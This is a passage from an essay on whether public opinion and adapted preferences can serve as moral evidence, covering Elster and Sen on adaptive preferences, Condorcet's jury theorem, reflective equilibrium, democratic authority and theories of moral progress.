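People can also come to prefer what they have because they can't get anything else. The philosopher Jon Elster calls a preference *adaptive* if a person has unconsciously fitted it to the options available. His book *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The fox stopped wanting the grapes because he couldn't have them, so his indifference can't justify keeping them from him. But a government that judged policies only by how far people get what they want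 would see no harm in doing so.

Elster's chapter in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982) applies this to the Industrial Revolution. Suppose that people in pre-industrial Britain were content with village life, and that industry gave them more goods but raised their hopes even faster. The villagers' preferences would favour the old society and the factory workers' preferences the new one, so, as in the example of A and B, preferences alone can't rank the two. Total satisfaction, if it could be measured, might favour the villages, but Elster doesn't accept that this would make village life better. He thinks that people who want more and are frustrated can be better off than people resigned to their lot, because a gain in *autonomy*, or having wants that are truly one's own, can outweigh a loss of contentment.

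He admits that this argument has a gap, because the workers' frustration may have come from unrealistic expectations of getting ahead rather than from new aspirations. If so, someone who cares only about satisfaction could discount the frustration as a mistake and still welcome industry, without giving autonomy any separate weight.

Elster doesn't count a preference as adaptive if a person deliberately trained herself to value what she has, as the Stoics recommended, and he thinks such a preference can be autonomous. To tell the two kinds of preference apart, he tentatively proposes that when a person's options change, she may become indifferent between two things she used to rank, but she shouldn't reverse the ranking. His example of a reversal is a man who would rather be free than be a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside, the man decides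 that being a guard is best of all, even better than being free, though losing his freedom gave him no reason to think better of guards.

### Contentment among the deprived

The economist Amartya Sen was concerned more with what such preferences hide than with how they form. People who have been poor, ill or subordinate all their lives often learn to take pleasure in small mercies, and may then report as much satisfaction as people who have far more. Sen cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only about one widow in 40 did. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, so it is hard to believe they were so much healthier. A government that distributed medical care according to these answers would have sent nearly all of it to the widowers.

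Sen and Williams add in their introduction that people under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom. Freedom can still be valuable to them. If so, a lack of demand for something in a survey doesn't prove that it's unimportant.

Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum therefore propose to judge institutions by people's *capabilities*, what they are really able to do and be. Nussbaum lists ten central ones, including living a life of normal length, being safe from violence, and taking part in politics. On this approach, the widows' health counts whether or not they complain about it. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) accepts that her list includes things many women have not wanted for themselves, but argues that governments should provide opportunities, such as the right to vote, and leave people free not to use them.

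In the example, capabilities could break the tie between A and B. If women under A die ten years earlier than women under B, that is evidence to consider alongside the score of 8 that women under A give it. But somebody has to decide which capabilities belong on the list.

### The case for trusting adapted preferences

Nussbaum hopes that people from different traditions can agree on a list. Including people with adaptive preferences may reproduce the resignation that the list was meant to correct, but whoever excludes them has already decided which preferences count. Circumstances have also shaped the preferences of the people most likely to draw up such lists. Kohn found that people who make their own decisions at work value independence more. Few jobs offer as much independence as a philosophy professor's, so Elster's preference for autonomy over contentment may come partly from his job.

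Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that adapting to one's options is often rational. A violinist who isn't good enough for an orchestra may come to love teaching, and she would gain nothing by still longing to join one. Everyone's tastes in food and work depend partly on what was available, and people normally have some reason to pursue what they want, whatever its origin. Bruckner would separate good adaptations from bad ones by asking whether the person endorses the preference on reflection. This is convincing when the limits are nobody's fault, but less so when a law bars women from orchestras, because the teacher's contentment is a good reason for her to keep teaching but no reason to keep the law.

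Other critics doubt that deprived people have adapted as much as outsiders suppose. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) describes three mistakes that outsiders make. They take a choice among bad options for what the person really wants. They overlook trade-offs, as when a woman risks HIV infection because refusing her husband would mean losing an income and her physical safety. And they mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. Harriet Baber's *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) similarly argues that a woman who seems resigned to her situation may still prefer a better one that isn't available, in which case her preferences count against the institution.

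Khader distrusts some preferences. She calls a preference adaptive if it is incompatible with a basically flourishing life, if it formed in conditions that make such a life difficult, and if the person might give it up after scrutinising it and experiencing something better. But she thinks outsiders should work out with the people concerned what flourishing means, rather than assume that those people lack autonomy. The reviewer objects to part of her reasoning, because telling people that their preferences are not their own may be disrespectful or unhelpful even if it is true.

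The most general reply to the circularity argument is that every preference, including a correct one, has causes. Most people who oppose slavery were taught to oppose it, and might have defended it if they had grown up on a plantation in 1800, but that doesn't make them wrong. So it is a mistake, though a common one, to treat someone's preference for low taxes as refuted because she grew up in Texas. The circularity argument still holds, because its conclusion is only that people's approval of their own institutions adds little to the case for those institutions, even if they are right to approve. Opponents of slavery can give arguments that don't mention how many people agree with them.

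### Would they endorse the preference if they knew its history?

If researchers can't accept every preference or dismiss every preference that has a cause, they need a way to decide which to accept. Bruckner's emphasis on reflection suggests telling people how they probably acquired a preference and seeing whether they keep it. Researchers could tell only a random half of a sample and compare the two halves.

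It is hard to know what to tell people about the history of their preferences. Even a good estimate of how East Germany affected its people on average can't explain why a particular woman in Leipzig wants the state to provide. People also judge that history by standards they learned in the same place. Someone raised under A may reply that A taught her what good government is, and someone raised under B may say the same about B, which would leave the table of scores unchanged. The test can also remove sound views, since a man who learns that he first opposed torture to impress a girlfriend might drop that view out of embarrassment.

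### Does it survive experience of both systems?

John Stuart Mill thought that the better of two pleasures is the one that people who know both prefer. To apply his idea to two institutions, A and B, researchers would need people raised under each who later lived under the other. If both groups ended up preferring B, their agreement would be evidence in B's favor. If each group preferred the system it had moved to, people had probably just adapted again. If each still preferred the system it grew up under, the preference probably came from upbringing.

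A change of mind after moving can be hard to interpret. Elster discusses a farm labourer who dislikes the idea of the city but comes to prefer it once he lives there. He may have learned what city life is like or resigned himself to it. Elster suggests checking whether the new preference lasts if the labourer goes back. It usually should if it came from learning, but should reverse if it came from resignation. The test isn't perfect, because addictions can last too.

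Few people are suitable, because migrants are not typical and nobody can spend a whole childhood in each system. East Germans experienced both systems without emigrating, but all of them experienced communism first, and hardly any westerners lived under it. Governments could in principle give people more experience of alternatives, but Elster warns that people moved between farm and city every other year would be better informed but have less character. A visitor also can't find out what a system is like when everyone in it has grown up with it, which may matter a great deal for institutions that depend on trust, such as a welfare state.

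### Did they have real alternatives?

Elster points out that if someone is free not to do something, and knows it, necessity can't be why she wants to do it. Researchers could therefore ask what options people had, and knew about, when they formed a preference, and compare people who were otherwise alike but had different options. If women who can afford to leave their husbands approve of traditional marriage much less than women who can't, some of the second group's approval is probably resignation.

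But a new option doesn't always change a preference. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses women who still preferred to be subordinate to men after gaining access to small loans. Perhaps the preference was never adaptive, or had outlasted its cause. Or the loans may not have given the women a real alternative. Khader describes one woman whose husband became more violent as she earned more. To find out whether a woman had a real alternative, researchers would need to know what would happen if she used her new income to live differently, and they can't learn that by asking about her income.

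Real alternatives are even rarer for institutions as large as a tax system, which nobody chooses individually. But a preference formed without alternatives can still be right, as when people who have never had to drink dirty water prefer clean water. If pollsters discarded every answer from people without alternatives, they would discard the answers of the poor first, and the widows near Calcutta would have no say. Pollsters could learn more by asking these people what they would want if other options were safe and affordable.

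## Is majority opinion evidence of what is right?

People whose institutions have shaped their views may still be right slightly more often than wrong. If so, and if their mistakes are unrelated, the majority view in a large group will almost always be right. The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published this result in 1785, and it remains the best argument for treating a poll as moral evidence.

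### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem applies to a group voting on a question with two possible answers, as a jury does. Under certain conditions, a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out these conditions. One answer must be correct, whatever the group decides. Every member must have the same chance, above 50%, of choosing it. Members must also be independent, so that one person's being right does not change the chance that anyone else is.

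Suppose each person is right 55% of the time. In a group of three, the majority is right if two or three people are, which has a probability of

3 × 0.55² × 0.45 + 0.55³ = 0.575

Among 1,001 people, about 551 will be right on average. The standard deviation, or typical distance from that average, is √(1,001 × 0.55 × 0.45), about 16. The majority is wrong only if 500 people or fewer are right, which is more than three standard deviations below the average and happens less than once in 1,000 votes. Gallup questioned 1,001 adults in May 2026, so on these assumptions the majority in an ordinary opinion poll would almost always be right about moral questions.

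But if each person is right only 45% of the time, then by the same arithmetic the majority is wrong over 99.9% of the time. Large groups magnify whatever tendency individuals have, so the argument depends on knowing that people do better than chance.

It is hard to show that majority opinion is evidence of what is right. In 1906 the scientist Francis Galton studied a competition to guess the weight of an ox at a cattle fair, and found that the middle guess was within 0.8% of the actual weight. Nobody can check moral opinions against a known answer as he checked the guesses. Even the historical record helps only someone who already has a view about which majorities were right.

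Condorcet's conditions don't hold for American polls on same-sex marriage. Most Americans opposed legalising it in 1996 and most supported it in 2026. Unless the right answer changed in between, one of those majorities was wrong. That should almost never happen if each had a 99.9% chance of being right.

### What a shared upbringing does

Independence is the condition most likely to fail. A secret ballot stops people from copying one another's votes, but their errors can still have a common cause. Jurors who never speak to each other can all believe the same lying witness, and people who have never met can learn the same prejudice from the same schoolbooks.

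Suppose people are normally right 55% of the time, but there is a 30% chance that their era has given all of them an upbringing that lowers this to 45%. With 1,001 people, the probability of a correct majority is about

0.7 × 0.999 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.70

| People asked | Majority right, if each is right 55% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 45% of the time | Majority right, with a 30% risk of a misleading upbringing |
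|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 52% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% | 64% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 70% |
| 1,000,001 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 70% |

Asking a million people instead of a thousand doesn't make the majority more likely to be right, because the remaining risk is that a shared influence has misled everyone. The size of the majority doesn't help either, because about 55% of people will agree with each other regardless of whether their upbringing was good or bad, and the pollster can't tell which it was.

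Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, prove a theorem for groups like this. They let people's accuracy depend on shared circumstances, such as the available evidence, and require independence only among people in the same circumstances. They also assume that helpful circumstances are at least as likely as equally misleading ones, so an accuracy of 55% must be at least as likely as one of 45%. Larger groups then do better than smaller ones but remain fallible. As the group grows, its chance of being right approaches the probability that the circumstances are helpful plus half the probability that they are neither helpful nor misleading, which is 70% in the example.

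If misleading upbringings were more common than helpful ones, asking more people would make the majority less likely to be right. If the risk of a misleading upbringing were 60%, one person chosen at random would be right 49% of the time, and the majority of a very large group only 40% of the time.

In Condorcet's jury theorem, raising each person's accuracy from 55% to 60% makes almost no difference to a group of 1,001, because its majority is already nearly always right. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's version, better education can make public opinion much more reliable. If it cut the risk of a misleading upbringing from 30% to 15%, a large majority would be right 85% of the time instead of 70%.

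A little imitation can also cancel the advantage in accuracy that a large group has over one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model in which each person has some chance of copying an opinion leader. Suppose the leader is right 55% of the time, and each follower copies him one time in five and otherwise judges independently with the same accuracy. Each follower then has a 64% chance of being right when the leader is right (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.55) and a 44% chance when he is wrong (0.8 × 0.55). In a large group, the majority will therefore almost always side with the leader and be right only about 55% of the time.

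Pollsters would learn more by asking people whose errors have different causes. Suppose three societies each have an independent 30% risk that upbringing misleads the majority. At least two of the three majorities will be right 78% of the time. With eleven such societies, most of the majorities will be right 92% of the time. But few societies have unrelated histories. People in different eras may also contradict each other, as Americans did in 1996 and 2026. If both majorities ran the same 30% risk, then given that they disagree, each is equally likely to be the mistaken one. To prefer the later one, we need a reason to think people had corrected their views, for example by getting to know gay people and discarding false beliefs about them.

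### A correct answer to vote on

Dietrich and Spiekermann say in *Jury Theorems* that the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems is that one alternative is objectively correct. It must be correct before anyone votes, or there would be nothing for the majority to get right. This doesn't require moral facts that exist independently of all human thought. For example, if a society has already settled on a standard of fairness, its members can be right or wrong about whether a new tax meets it.

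Respondents also have to be answering the same question. Some people asked about a top tax rate may consider what is fair to everyone, while others consider what would leave them better off. If everyone answered from self-interest, and judged their own interests fairly well, the majority would usually identify the policy that benefits most people, which isn't necessarily the right one. Suppose a tax change gives 60 people $10 each and costs 40 people $100 each. If all 100 answered from self-interest, 60% would favour the change, although it would give the winners a total of $600 and cost the losers $4,000.

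### Starting from considered judgments

Another argument for taking people's moral opinions seriously is that moral reasoning has to start from them. A philosopher who rejects a theory because it would allow a sheriff to frame an innocent man is relying on the judgment that framing him is wrong. If no such judgment counted as evidence, it would be hard to say why anyone should prefer one moral theory to another.

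John Rawls gave the best-known account of how to use these judgments in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, a person begins with her considered judgments and looks for principles that would explain them and extend to new cases. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises whichever seems less convincing after examining the arguments. She reaches *reflective equilibrium* when her principles and judgments agree. In the "wide" version that Rawls preferred, she also considers rival principles and work in psychology and economics about people and societies. She may end up abandoning even her initial convictions.

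People's views about talent show why they may need to reconcile their principles with their judgments about particular cases. *Reflective Equilibrium* (Baderin, 2017) describes an experiment in which Christopher Freiman and Shaun Nichols found that people reject the general principle that anyone can deserve extra rewards for talents they were lucky to have. But when one person in a concrete case outperforms another only because of natural talent, people tend to say that the more talented person deserves more. A pollster could report either result as the public's view of what people deserve. Someone seeking reflective equilibrium has to give up the principle, change her mind about the case, or find a distinction that reconciles them. She might decide that people deserve credit for using a talent but not for having it.

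A considered judgment also has to meet conditions that poll answers often don't. The person making it must be informed, disinterested, and not frightened or upset, and Rawls set aside judgments that people make with hesitation. A poll on rent control, by contrast, counts a landlord's answer like anyone else's, even though he has a financial stake in the policy.

Baderin argues that surveys can come closer to these conditions. Researchers can control the setting and screen out people who have a personal stake or don't know the facts. If answers vary strongly with social class, researchers can suspect self-interest. She would leave the principles to philosophers and ask the public only about particular cases, which philosophers tend to see in the light of theories they already hold. The public would be like assistants who classify the results of an experiment without knowing what the scientist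 hopes to find. The philosopher would start from the majority's judgment, give it less weight where people disagree more, and sometimes reject it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a study in which the order and framing of the cases influenced professional philosophers too, and neither expertise nor reflection reduced the effect. This weakens a reply philosophers might make, that they have thought about these cases for longer. A better objection to Baderin's proposal is that survey respondents, unlike the philosopher, have no chance to reconsider. In Rawls's method, the person who holds a judgment can revise it after seeing what follows from it.

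The experiment in which Americans and Norwegians divided six dollars between two workers comes close to what Baderin has in mind, because they judged a concrete case in which they had no stake. But 78% of Norwegians split the money equally when one worker had won it in a lottery, compared with 54% of Americans, so good conditions for judgment don't remove the influence of where people grew up.

### Singer's objection

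In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) objects that reflective equilibrium gives too much weight to judgments that evolution and culture have produced. He argues that a scientific theory has to explain observations, but a moral theory answers the question of what we ought to do, and the best moral theory could reject all our ordinary moral judgments.

His main example is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people think diverting the trolley is right. In another version, the only way to stop it is to push a very large stranger off a footbridge into its path. Most people think this is wrong, although one person still dies and five live. Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains as they considered such cases, and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when the act involved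 harming someone at close range, as pushing does. People who approved of such acts took longer to answer, perhaps because they had to overcome a first reaction.

Singer suggests that our ancestors could kill only at close quarters, so we have inherited strong feelings about pushing people but not about throwing switches. It makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago, so he sees no point in looking for a principle to justify treating the cases differently. Culture can have a similar effect. People who have left Christianity may still judge abortion or euthanasia by intuitions they learned from Christian parents and teachers.

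His argument also limits what pollsters could gain by combining answers from many societies. All humans share an evolutionary history, so agreement across sixty countries might show only that people have inherited the same reactions.

Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that the wide version can accommodate Singer's point. Folke Tersman argues that someone who finds the evolutionary explanation convincing can exclude or revise the suspect judgments. Singer answers that a method this accommodating is close to empty. But T. M. Scanlon points out that it still prohibits declaring a whole class of judgments sound or worthless before the reasoning begins.

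Singer needs some intuitions too. He thinks it right to push the stranger because five deaths are worse than one, a judgment he calls a rational intuition. He argues that evolution is unlikely to have produced it, because natural selection gave us little concern for strangers as such. But he doesn't rule out culture as its source, and he admits that separating rational judgments from inherited ones would be difficult. His argument is therefore more convincing against particular intuitions whose causes we know and which are morally irrelevant than against moral judgments in general. It also rests partly on brain-imaging results that he called preliminary.

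### A right to decide, even wrongly

Public opinion can matter even if it isn't evidence of what is right. When Californians voted down the billionaire tax in November 2026, a supporter who trusted the majority's judgment should have become less confident that the tax was right. But a supporter who thought the majority was mistaken could keep her opinion and still accept that the state must not collect the tax, because everyone affected had been entitled to vote. On her view, the majority has authority even if voters are no better than chance at judging taxes.

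Jeremy Waldron defends a view like this in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). People who disagree about justice still need common laws, and majority voting respects them as equals by giving each person's view the same weight. Thomas Christiano reaches a similar conclusion from a principle of equality. As *Equality, Bias, and the Right to an Equal Say* (2020) summarises his reasoning, justice requires society to advance everyone's interests equally, but people disagree about what this involves and their judgment is limited. They therefore need rules that visibly treat them as equals, and Christiano thinks only democracy provides these. Viehoff argues in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (2014) that someone should obey a law she dislikes because everyone had an equal say in making it, and by disobeying she fails to respect their equality.

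A survey doesn't give everyone an equal say. Almost nobody in the country takes part, and the pollster chooses the questions. If a sample contains half as many Black respondents as it should, the pollster may count each of their answers twice, which is sensible for estimating public opinion but would be unacceptable in an election. Respondents usually answer without hearing the other side. They also know their answers won't become law, so they don't have to consider whether they would accept responsibility for the result.

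This contrast between voting and answering a survey is not sharp, because individual voters also have little responsibility for the result. In a large electorate one vote almost never decides the outcome, and many people vote mainly to express an opinion. But a campaign gives voters time to hear objections, and together they have to live with what they choose. Deliberative polls, in which a sample of people discuss an issue before answering, also let participants hear objections, but they don't give everyone a vote.

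Surveys can still help a democracy work. Legislators can use them between elections to learn what their constituents want, and to see when the law leaves out a group whose members rarely vote. Researchers can also ask people on the losing side whether they think the procedure was fair. But on this view, poll results only inform the people who make the decision and have to answer for it.

The majority's authority also has limits. Christiano argues in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* that the equality that justifies democracy also justifies liberal rights and an economic minimum, so a majority has no authority to take these away. If the right to marry is one of those rights, American majorities had no authority to deny it to gay couples in 1996. We need moral argument rather than another poll to decide whether it is.

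### Three ways to read the same survey

How much the Norwegians' and Americans' answers prove also depends on what makes a moral claim true. A *moral realist* thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. She can treat the answers of the 78% of Norwegians and 54% of Americans who split the lottery winner's money as evidence of what is right, but she doesn't know how reliable that evidence is. Spectators in both countries faced the same situation, so if there is one right way to divide the money, a larger share of people got it wrong in one country than in the other. The survey doesn't show which country that is, so a realist would examine how people came to their views and what reasons they can give.

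*Constructivists* hold that moral truths are the result of a suitable procedure, such as agreement under fair conditions. They can use surveys to learn what people bring to the procedure, but the 78% don't make an equal split right by favouring it. Rawls, in his later work, looked for principles that people could agree on given how they see themselves and their society. Norwegians and Americans might see these things differently and so arrive at different principles, and Singer objects that this would make ethics relative to culture. Constructivists can also use Condorcet's theorem once a society has settled its principles, because its members may then be right or wrong about what the principles imply. The theorem doesn't apply to a vote that is part of the procedure for settling them.

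A survey comes closest to direct moral evidence for a *relativist*, who thinks that right and wrong depend on a society's own standards. She still has to decide whether those standards are what most people say, what the law requires, or what people would defend on reflection. Americans are divided 54% to 46% on how to divide a lottery winner's money, so there may be no American standard on that question. She also cannot use surveys to rank societies, or to show that a change of opinion was an improvement, because on her view each society and each generation is right by its own standards.

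## What does past moral change imply about today's opinions?

If a whole generation can be wrong about morality, people today should ask whether their own generation is wrong too. In 1958, only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people, according to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021). In 1968, the year after the Supreme Court legalised such marriages nationwide, 20% approved. Approval first reached a majority in 1997 and was 94% by 2021.

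Compulsory sterilisation went from popular to disreputable in the United States. By 1931, 28 of the 48 states had laws that let officials sterilise people they considered unfit to have children, according to Cohen's *Imbeciles*, a history of the Supreme Court case that upheld such laws in 1927. In a 1937 Fortune magazine poll, two-thirds of Americans supported sterilising "mental defectives", 63% supported sterilising criminals, and only 15% opposed both. The states had sterilised an estimated 60,000 people by the 1960s, according to The New Atlantis. North Carolina has since offered compensation to survivors.

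The poll may exaggerate how much people cared. *Professional Response to the American Sterilization Movement During the 1930s* argues that the movement never had great public support and that professionals dominated it. The poll and the paper could both be right, since people often give interviewers an opinion on something they have hardly considered. Some Americans did care enough to oppose sterilisation. In Colorado, where about 12% of the population was Catholic, church leaders and members helped to defeat four sterilisation bills in a row.

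Cases like these are the basis of an inductive argument, which generalises from past majorities to present ones:

1. Majorities in the past held moral views that most people now reject.
2. They were about as sincere and confident as people are today.
3. Nothing about the present makes its majorities immune to the same kind of mistake.
4. So some of today's majority views are probably wrong.

People who make this argument naturally choose embarrassing examples, and old polls have many. In one poll from The Palimpsest's *Gallups galore*, a selection from 1936 to 1971, 82% said a married woman shouldn't earn money if her husband could support her. But the selection also includes majority views that most people would still share. In 1942, 78% thought that women who replaced men in industry should get the same wages, and in 1960, 72% thought birth control information should be available to anyone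 who wanted it. Rosenfeld's finding that opinion on the median survey question moved by 5.4 points also suggests that complete reversals are rare, at least over a few decades.

The conclusion would hold, however, even if the majority were wrong on only a few questions. Suppose that each of today's majority views has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right on all of 50 questions is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, yet any one of those views is still 90% likely to be right. The argument therefore gives little reason to abandon any particular opinion, though it is a good reason to doubt that the majority is right about everything.

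### An ongoing moral catastrophe

The philosopher Evan Williams argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that Western societies, and the United States in particular, are probably guilty of a *moral catastrophe* without knowing it. He means serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many people share responsibility. Slavery was one such catastrophe, and he blames Americans who bought what slaves produced as well as slave owners.

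Williams assumes moral realism and says he is writing mainly for people who share that view. He also assumes that a sincere act can still be gravely wrong. Some Nazis may have sincerely believed they were improving the world, but he thinks their lives were still moral failures, whether their mistake was moral or factual. In his view, a man who thinks Jews deserve death for rejecting Jesus and a man who thinks they are plotting to overthrow civilisation are taking part in the same crime.

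Williams starts from the premise that almost every other society has had serious moral blind spots. These societies oppressed people because of their race, sex, religion or birth, fought needless wars, and routinely tortured prisoners. He admits that he is not a historian and that his belief that many wrongdoers were sincere is largely an impression. He then argues that we are in much the same position. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. Williams also argues that the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, and his own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

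Modern societies may make moral errors less often than Rome did, because they have a free press, votes for women and the poor, and a long record of earlier mistakes to learn from. But they also have more power to do large-scale harm, and new technology raises questions that no earlier generation had to answer.

Williams has another argument that doesn't depend on history. A society can go wrong in many ways, for example over abortion, imprisonment, world poverty, animals or future generations. Suppose someone is 95% confident, about each of 15 practices, that it is not a catastrophe. If the 15 judgments are independent, the chance that all of them are correct is

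0.95¹⁵ = 0.46

So it is more likely than not that at least one practice is catastrophic. Like the jury theorem, this calculation depends heavily on independence. Williams points out that some possible errors exclude each other, since a country can't be punishing the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 errors excluded one another, the chance of avoiding them all would fall to 1 − (15 × 0.05), or 25%. If they would all come from the same flawed idea, either every practice would be catastrophic or none would, and the chance of avoiding them all would be 95%. The result also depends on the starting figure. Someone who is 99% confident about each practice, and treats them as independent, has an 86% chance of being right about them all.

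Societies can't play safe on each issue, because a mistake in either direction could often be catastrophic. A country may be fighting too many foreign wars, or failing to rescue people it ought to rescue. Williams therefore recommends research that would reveal mistakes sooner, and laws that are easy to change once people recognise a mistake. He favours clauses that make a law expire unless legislators who have lived under it choose to renew it. He warns against measures like the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861. If the states had ratified it, the federal government would have had no power to abolish slavery, and no later amendment could have granted that power.

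He would accept large sacrifices of comfort and privacy to speed up intellectual progress, but concedes that such measures might themselves be mistakes. The case for keeping policy reversible is stronger, because it holds even if a catastrophe is fairly unlikely. A legislature can follow today's majority without making its decisions hard for a later majority to reverse.

### Judging the past without present standards

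The inductive argument seems to undermine itself. We use today's standards to judge that the majority in 1958 was wrong about interracial marriage, but the argument's conclusion is that some of those standards are mistaken.

The argument can be repaired without saying which majority was right about interracial marriage. If the 1958 majority was wrong, then large majorities can be badly wrong about morality, and today's may be too. If the 1958 majority was right, then today's 94% are wrong. Only someone who thinks both majorities were right, as a relativist might, can avoid this conclusion.

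The two majorities do have to disagree about the same thing. Jobs were scarce in November 1936, so some of the 82% who objected to married women earning money may have wanted to save them for families with no other income. Someone with that reason could have objected in 1936 and approved in 1960 without contradiction.

We can't tell from the repaired argument which majority was mistaken. One way to find out is to look for factual errors that people at the time could have recognised by their own standards of evidence. Eugenicists, who wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children, claimed that low intelligence, crime and poverty were largely hereditary. Raymond Pearl, a biologist and former eugenicist, attacked their work in 1927 as prejudice "solemnly put forth as science". In 1934 the American Neurological Association set up a committee to study sterilisation, and it found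 no scientific basis for a programme. Time's *Sterilization Flayed* reported the committee's criticisms in 1936, the year before Fortune's poll. An American who wanted sterilisation laws because he believed the eugenicists was therefore mistaken by his own standards, and he could have learned this from Time.

But most people today would still object to forced sterilisation if the eugenicists had been right about heredity, so the factual error is not the main reason they condemn those laws. Some supporters also had other motives, such as saving the cost of institutional care, and correcting the biology would not have changed their minds.

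We can also compare majorities by whether they ignored the people affected. Cohen writes that the victims of sterilisation were most often poor women, and that officials in Virginia often didn't tell people what was being done to them. In 1968, 56% of non-white Americans approved of interracial marriage, but only 17% of white Americans did.

Pollsters couldn't have corrected this by interviewing everyone. Since those two figures average 20%, only about 8% of the sample can have been non-white. Even if all of them had approved, the national figure would have been only about 23%. Giving Black Americans' views more influence than that requires a moral premise, such as that people who want to marry should have more say about it than people who merely disapprove. Many white Americans in 1968 would have rejected this premise.

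We also have to decide whose interests count. Williams notes that if pigs are even a hundredth as conscious as humans, and the wrong of killing depends on consciousness, then killing 100 million of them a year in the United States is a catastrophe. Surveys can't record the pigs' views. Opponents of abortion say that the law leaves out the interests of the unborn, and supporters of abortion rights say that a ban leaves out those of women. Both sides are objecting to exclusion, so a rule against exclusion can't decide between them.

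The direction in which individuals change their minds is another clue. In 1991, 64% of Americans aged 18 to 29 approved of interracial marriage, as did 56% of those aged 30 to 49 and 27% of those over 50. Thirty years later, 91% of people over 50 approved. Nearly all of them were adults in 1991, so many must have changed their minds. Mill's test is to trust people who know both sides, which supports their later view, although some may only have adapted to the opinions around them.

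### Does moral opinion have a direction?

The philosopher Michael Huemer sees the same history as grounds for confidence. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016), he responds to philosophers who think that evolution and culture explain our moral beliefs so well that we have no reason to think those beliefs are true. He argues that over the centuries most of the world has moved towards liberal values, by which he means recognising people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity, and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. Slavery, torture as a legal procedure and wars of conquest were once widely accepted, but few people now defend them.

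Huemer thinks debunking explanations can't account for the shift towards liberal values across so many cultures. Natural selection is too slow to have changed values so much in a few centuries, and it is unlikely to have favoured concern for strangers. Culture explains why children share their parents' values, but not why so many cultures changed in the same direction. He concludes that liberal values are probably correct, and that people gradually came to recognise this, led by reformers who were less biased than their neighbours. If he is right, later majorities are generally more reliable than earlier ones, and the inductive argument from past moral mistakes overestimates how many remain.

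Jeroen Hopster replies in *Explaining Historical Moral Convergence* (2020) that several ordinary causes explain the trend better. Technology and economic growth have made societies more alike. As people deal with more strangers, they need rules that help them cooperate. They also learn from disasters, notice inconsistencies in their own views, and pick up the values of those around them. None of these causes requires moral truths that exist independently of human minds. And if people can recognise moral truths by intuition, as Huemer's explanation holds, it is strange that most societies tolerated slavery for thousands of years.

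The number of countries that have changed is weaker evidence than it looks, because the countries influenced one another. European empires imposed their laws on much of the world, and richer countries have promoted their values through trade, aid and entertainment.

Hopster's explanation still allows for moral change that is more than fashion. Whether or not moral realism is true, there is good reason to trust a new view if people reached it by learning from a disaster or removing an inconsistency, but not if they copied it from a powerful neighbour.

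American opinion on the death penalty shows the danger of treating a trend in opinion as moral evidence. In Gallup's polls, support for executing convicted murderers fell from 68% in 1953 to 42% in 1966, rose to 80% in 1994, and fell again to 53% by 2024. Someone who assumed that opinion moves towards the truth would have concluded in 1966 that the death penalty was wrong and in 1994 that it was right.

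Crime probably explains part of this. The murder rate roughly doubled between the mid-1960s and 1980, and fell steeply after the early 1990s. People who fear murder may want harsher punishment without changing their view of what murderers deserve. Some may believe that executions deter murder, although the US National Research Council concluded in 2012 that existing studies could not show whether they do. Support also depends on the alternative offered. In 2019, 56% told Gallup that they favoured the death penalty, but only 36% chose it over life imprisonment without parole.

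Reformers can also win and later lose. The United States banned alcohol in 1920 after a long moral campaign and ended the ban in 1933. In 1942, 64% of people with an opinion said they would vote against bringing it back. Looking at which side calls itself progressive doesn't help either. In New Jersey, reform groups including the League of Women Voters campaigned for a sterilisation law, and the Catholic Church helped stop it.

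### What would make a change moral progress?

*Moral progress* is an improvement in moral views or practices. To avoid assuming that later views are better, several philosophers look at how a change came about. If people dropped a view because they learned that it relied on false beliefs, most of us would count that in favour of the change, whatever we think of the result.

*Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014), Elizabeth Anderson's study of how Britain abolished slavery, adds a test for bias. People with power over others tend to mistake what suits them for what is right. They seldom discover this by thinking alone, and are more likely to do so when the people they dominate, and those people's allies, petition, protest or refuse to cooperate. We can recognise this kind of bias without knowing the moral truth, just as we can distrust a judge who owns shares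 in the defendant's company. So a view that has survived open challenge from those it harms deserves more trust than one that nobody was free to challenge. Anderson also thinks societies learn by trying new arrangements and seeing whether the predicted disasters happen.

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell focus on inclusion as a form of moral progress. They argue that humans can extend moral concern well beyond their own group, but are more likely to do so when they feel safe and prosperous. People under threat tend to exclude outsiders again, which would explain why progress can reverse. Buchanan and Powell also count it as progress when people stop condemning something that was never wrong.

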